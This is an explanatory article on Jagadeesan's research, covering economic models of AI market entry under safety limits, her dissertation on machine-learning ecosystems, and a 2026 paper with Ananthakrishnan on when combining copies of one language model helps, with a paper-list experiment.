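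Suppose the useful and safe answers are an average squared distance of 1 apart, and the incumbent has unlimited data but a safety limit of 0.49. It can label at most 70 per cent of its questions with the useful answer. The model's answers then lie 30 per cent of the way from useful to safe, so the performance loss is 0.3², or 0.09, which more data can't reduce.

A newcomer without a safety limit uses only useful answers. Its loss comes entirely from having too little data, and with N data points it is about N^(−ν). For ν, Jagadeesan and colleagues took 0.34, an estimate from real language models. Ignoring constants, the newcomer then needs about 1,200 data points to match the incumbent's infinite supply. In general it needs on the order of

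(√L − √τ)^(−2/ν)

data points, where L is the squared distance between the two kinds of answer and τ is the incumbent's safety limit. If the limit in the example were 0.81 instead of 0.49, the incumbent's loss would be only 0.01 and the newcomer would need about 640 times as much data.

Real incumbents have limited data, and the newcomer's advantage depends on how much they have. If the incumbent has very little data, the newcomer needs about the same amount, because the shortage hurts both companies more than safety does. With a larger data set, the incumbent has to avoid fitting its safety labels too closely, which makes each extra data point less useful. In this range, doubling the incumbent's data raises the newcomer's requirement by only about 68 per cent. Eventually, more data for the incumbent doesn't raise the newcomer's requirement at all.

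A newcomer with its own safety limit can still enter the market if that limit is looser than the incumbent's, but it needs more data as the two limits get closer. Each halving of the gap between the best performance the two companies could reach with unlimited data means the newcomer needs about 8 times as much data when the gap is large, and about 15 times as much or more when it is smaller.

Some laws treat large companies more strictly, such as the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives extra duties to platforms with more than 45 million users a month. In the model, such rules can make a market more competitive, but new companies get in because they can be less safe. Jagadeesan and colleagues warned that this could lead to a "race to the bottom".

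How far the result applies to real markets is uncertain. Data is the only resource in the model, so a newcomer that has enough of it might still be unable to afford the computing power. The users in the model all want the same things, don't care about safety once a company meets its limit, and can't choose a cheaper language model. Linear regression matches how language models improve with data when they have one goal, but Jagadeesan and colleagues left it to future work to check whether this holds for two. Some kinds of safety also don't reduce performance, and if a single language model can be the best at both, an incumbent with unlimited data keeps its users however strict the rules are.

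The model also doesn't account for when companies enter a market or deploy their systems. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that companies may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments, which leaves it with too few companies. Competition can also make companies deploy their systems earlier than is good for society.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn have modelled a race between AI companies, as UChicago News reported in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. They found that when there are few competitors, giving them more resources can improve safety. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of companies and then supporting those that remain, according to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy. If that is right, strict rules that apply only to large companies could backfire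 by bringing in more competitors and speeding up the race.

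## The dissertation, Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania, 2025 to 2026

Researchers usually evaluate a machine learning model on its own, by giving it test questions and counting the errors. In her 651-page dissertation, *Steering Machine Learning Ecosystems of Interacting Agents* (2025), Jagadeesan argues that this misses effects that appear only when the model interacts with people, companies and other models. For example, testing any one of the three music apps described earlier would show that it became more accurate after learning listeners' ages, but not that some listeners could no longer find a suitable app.

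Her examples of such effects are clickbait on recommendation platforms and, more recently, safety violations and market concentration among companies that offer language models. She traces them to the incentives of everyone involved and to how companies train their models. For example, her result about newcomers to the AI market depends both on large companies' incentive to avoid a scandal and on how models improve with more data.

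The first part of the dissertation is about competition between model providers. Its chapters cover developers who fine-tune a pretrained model, companies that train language models, recommendation platforms, and the power of a digital platform. The second part examines how recommendation algorithms affect what creators make and how generative models affect which users make content. The third part is about repeated interactions between one person and one model. It develops algorithms that account for incentives and ways to evaluate these interactions when the person and the model have competing preferences.

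Jordan and Steinhardt chaired the dissertation committee together. The other members were Haghtalab, Anca Dragan and Federico Echenique.

Jagadeesan gave talks with the same title at Northwestern in January 2025 and at UW–Madison in April. The Madison talk covered tools for assessing how a proposed AI policy would affect market entry, compliance with safety rules, and user welfare. These goals can conflict. For example, a regulator who counted only competitors would approve of stricter safety rules for large companies, even if newcomers entered the market by being less safe.

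Jagadeesan also wrote a position paper with Sarah Dean, Evan Dong and Liu Leqi on the role of mathematical models in studying how AI and its users shape each other. An early version appeared at a 2024 workshop on recommendation ecosystems.

Evaluating a market is much harder than evaluating one model, because it requires knowing which other models people could use and how they choose between them. Jagadeesan's papers mostly assume or simulate these choices, so they are better at showing that a policy could backfire than at predicting whether it will.

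### Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania

After Berkeley, Jagadeesan became a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, where she had a fellowship from the Stanford AI Lab. Sanmi Koyejo's group, Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, lists her among its postdocs.

She still gave Stanford as her affiliation on a 2026 paper. The University of Pennsylvania's *cis welcomes new faculty for 2025* lists five new arrivals in the computer science department but not her, so she probably started there in 2026. Two of her colleagues in the department, Surbhi Goel and Aaron Roth, showed with three co-authors in 2025 how combining different AI models can help produce results that match what people want. Jagadeesan's 2026 paper is about combining copies of the same model.

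### Combining copies of one model

A compound AI system uses several AI components instead of a single model. Often these are copies of one language model with different prompts. One copy might look for economics papers and another for computer science papers, and the system then merges their lists. Since the copies are identical, it isn't obvious why this should produce anything that one copy with a better prompt couldn't. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) worked out when it can. Nivasini Ananthakrishnan is a researcher at Berkeley. The paper is part of the ICML 2026 programme.

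They used a principal-agent model, in which a principal sets rewards and an agent acts to maximise them. For example, a shop owner who pays staff for each sale may get many small sales instead of a few large ones. In the paper, the principal is the AI system's designer, the agents are the copies of the language model, and each prompt sets a reward. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan had developed the model in 2020 for strategic classification, to find out when a decision rule leads people to improve and when it leads them to game it.

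Suppose a designer wants a list of 20 papers, half on complexity theory (how hard problems are for computers) and half on macroeconomics. The prompt can refer only to the broad subjects of computer science theory and economics. Each complexity paper adds 1 to the list's computer science theory score, and each macroeconomics paper adds 1 to the list's economics score. A paper on mechanism design, the study of auctions and similar rules, belongs partly to both subjects and adds 0.6 to each score.

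| List of 20 papers | Computer science theory | Economics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All complexity theory | 20 | 0 |
| All macroeconomics | 0 | 20 |
| Half of each | 10 | 10 |
| All mechanism design | 12 | 12 |

The model returns 20 complexity papers if the prompt rewards only computer science theory, and 20 macroeconomics papers if it rewards only economics. No prompt produces the mixed list of 10 papers of each kind, however it weighs the two subjects, because 20 mechanism design papers score higher than that list on both. The designer can still get the mixed list by prompting one copy of the model for each subject and taking half of each result.

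An output is elicitable if some reward and some budget would lead a single copy to return it. In symbols, x is elicitable if, for some R and E,

x ∈ argmax { R(F(y)) : y ≥ 0, Cy ≤ 0, y₁ + … + y_M ≤ E }.

An output y has M entries, one for each characteristic, such as the number of papers on a topic. E is the budget, which is 20 papers here and computing time in general. F(y) contains the features the prompt can refer to, here the two subject scores. R is the reward, which cannot fall when all the features rise. The condition Cy ≤ 0 describes the limits of the model's abilities, such as an inability to list real papers without adding some invented ones.

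An output is elicitable exactly when no change available to the model would use less of the budget without lowering any feature. The mixed list isn't elicitable, because the model can drop 6 complexity papers and 6 macroeconomics papers and add 10 on mechanism design, which keeps both scores at 10 and frees two places. A list of 20 complexity papers is elicitable, because it has no macroeconomics papers to drop, and replacing complexity papers with the same number of mechanism design papers would lower its computer science score.

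Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan call this way of getting a new output "support expansion" because the combined list includes a topic missing from every original list. They found two other mechanisms.

Feasibility expansion produces an output that is beyond the model's abilities. Suppose the model can't list real papers without adding at least as many invented ones. One prompt produces 10 real papers and 10 invented ones, and another produces the same 10 real papers and 10 different invented ones. Keeping only the titles that appear on both lists leaves the 10 real papers. Similar side effects are common in practice. For example, models that refuse toxic requests more often also tend to refuse harmless requests more often.

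Binding-set contraction produces an output that the model is capable of but that no single prompt can elicit. Suppose a designer wants general papers on deep learning, but a prompt can refer only to language or vision, and the model can't list a specialised paper without also listing a general one. A prompt for language produces 10 language papers and 10 general ones, and a prompt for vision produces 10 vision papers and the same 10 general ones. Keeping only the papers on both lists leaves the 10 general ones. The model's limitation helps the designer here, because without it the prompt for language would produce 20 language papers and no general ones. The name refers to "binding" constraints, where an output is right at the limit. Each original list has as many specialised papers as the model can include, but the overlap has none, so the constraint no longer binds.

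### When combining helps

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan proved that combining outputs adds nothing unless it uses at least one of these mechanisms. The combined output must either be beyond the abilities of a single copy or differ from every original output through support expansion or binding-set contraction. Otherwise, a single copy could produce the combined output whenever it could produce all of the originals, however crude the prompts are.

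Using one of the mechanisms isn't always enough. Suppose the model has no limitations, and three copies produce [0, 1, 1], [1, 0, 1] and [1, 1, 0], where each number is the amount of one topic. The system combines them into [1, 1, 1], which includes the topic missing from each original. If a single copy can't be made to produce [1, 1, 1], there must be a trade that cuts some topics and adds to at least one other, say the first. The same trade also works from [0, 1, 1], since it doesn't require cutting the first topic. So the designer couldn't have elicited [0, 1, 1] either.

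The main theorem gives the exact condition. Combining outputs can help, for at least some set of features, if and only if the result is beyond the abilities of a single copy or there is a change d that satisfies

{ u + λd : u ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0 } ∩ B(x⁽ᵏ⁾) = ∅ for every original output x⁽ᵏ⁾.

B(x) is the set of changes to x that save budget and stay within the model's abilities. The change d must belong to this set for the combined output and must increase at least one feature. The factor λ scales the change, and u is anything the model adds on top of it. These additions never lower a feature, so a change with additions is still attractive if it saves budget.

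In the example with 20 papers, d is the trade (−6, −6, +10), which drops 6 complexity papers and 6 macroeconomics papers and adds 10 on mechanism design. A list with only complexity papers has no macroeconomics papers to drop, so the model would have to add those 6 back. The trade then becomes (−6, 0, +10), which makes the list 4 papers longer instead of shorter. The same happens with a list of only macroeconomics papers, so the condition holds.

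The theorem has different implications for two common ways of combining outputs. Some systems keep only what the outputs have in common, similar to a debate where several copies of an AI model try to agree. The result can't include a topic that one of the outputs lacks, so in the theoretical model this method helps only if the copies have limited abilities. Other systems add the outputs together, as when a lead agent gives each copy a different subtask. This can't overcome the AI model's limits. For example, if no list has more real papers than invented ones, the merged list won't either. But adding outputs together can help even an AI model without limits if the designer can't say exactly what they want.

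Better models might therefore make the first method less useful without affecting the second. But the theory assumes that a copy always gives the same output for the same reward and budget. Real models make random errors, and comparing several answers to the same prompt can remove some of them, so keeping only what the answers share could remain useful even with very capable models.

### The reference-list experiment

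Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan tested the three mechanisms by asking GPT-4o-mini for lists of up to 20 papers. The same model then judged each paper's topics from its title. They averaged the results over 30 runs of each prompt. To see whether a single prompt could do as well, they tried every combination of the permitted subjects with "and", "or" and "exclude", and picked the prompt whose results came closest to the combined list.

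For support expansion, they merged a list on computer science theory with one on economics. For binding-set contraction, they took the overlap between a list on language processing and one on computer vision. For feasibility expansion, they took the overlap between a list on blockchain or cryptography and one on blockchain or distributed systems. The table shows the share of papers on each main topic. A paper can belong to several topics or none, so the shares don't have to add up to 100 per cent.

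| Mechanism | Topic | Combined list | Closest single prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support expansion | Complexity theory | 43% | 74% |
| | Macroeconomics | 47% | 0% |
| | Mechanism design | 4% | 7% |
| Binding-set contraction | Deep learning | 87% | 83% |
| | Older language methods | 0% | 11% |
| Feasibility expansion | Blockchain | 67% | 67% |
| | Cryptography | 0% | 0% |
| | Distributed systems | 22% | 39% |

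The effect is much larger for support expansion than for the other two. The differences across all topics add up to between 0.63 and 1.02 for support expansion, with 95 per cent confidence, but could add up to as little as 0.07 for the others.

Even the large gap depends on restricting the prompts to broad subjects. When Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan let a single prompt name complexity theory and macroeconomics directly, 52 per cent of the papers were on the first and 51 per cent on the second. A designer who can describe the list that precisely doesn't need a second copy. The experiment shows the mechanism can work with a real language model, but it doesn't measure how often people can't name what they want. There is some evidence that this happens, since users often leave requirements out of their prompts and models struggle to meet many requirements at once.

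Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan repeated the tests with GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini, different amounts of randomness, and pairs of different models. Support expansion worked every time. With GPT-5.4 at its least random setting, the closest single prompt covered both complexity theory and macroeconomics, but about a quarter of its papers were on mechanism design, the kind of substitution the theory predicts.

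The tests that depended on overlap were less reliable. With GPT-5-mini, the language and vision lists had no titles in common, so the combined list was empty. The same problem prevented feasibility expansion in two of the three pairs of different models.

Some of the successes are also doubtful. With GPT-5.4 at its least random setting, the overlap between the language and vision lists averaged only about 20 per cent deep learning papers, compared with about 87 per cent for the closest single prompt, probably because many of the overlaps were empty. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan count this as a success because no single prompt came close to the combined result, but someone looking for deep learning papers would do better with the single prompt. The evidence that merging lists helps is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence for taking their overlap.

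The theory also simplifies real systems. It assumes that the limits on a model's abilities are linear and that characteristics combine linearly into features. Each copy's reward depends only on its own output, which rules out debates where copies respond to one another over several rounds. The designer can't give the copies different tools or fine-tune them for different tasks. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan left it to future work to test whether established methods such as debate use these mechanisms, and to find evidence of binding-set contraction outside their experiment. The theorem also leaves out the cost of running more copies, so a designer still has to decide whether a newly available output is worth that cost.
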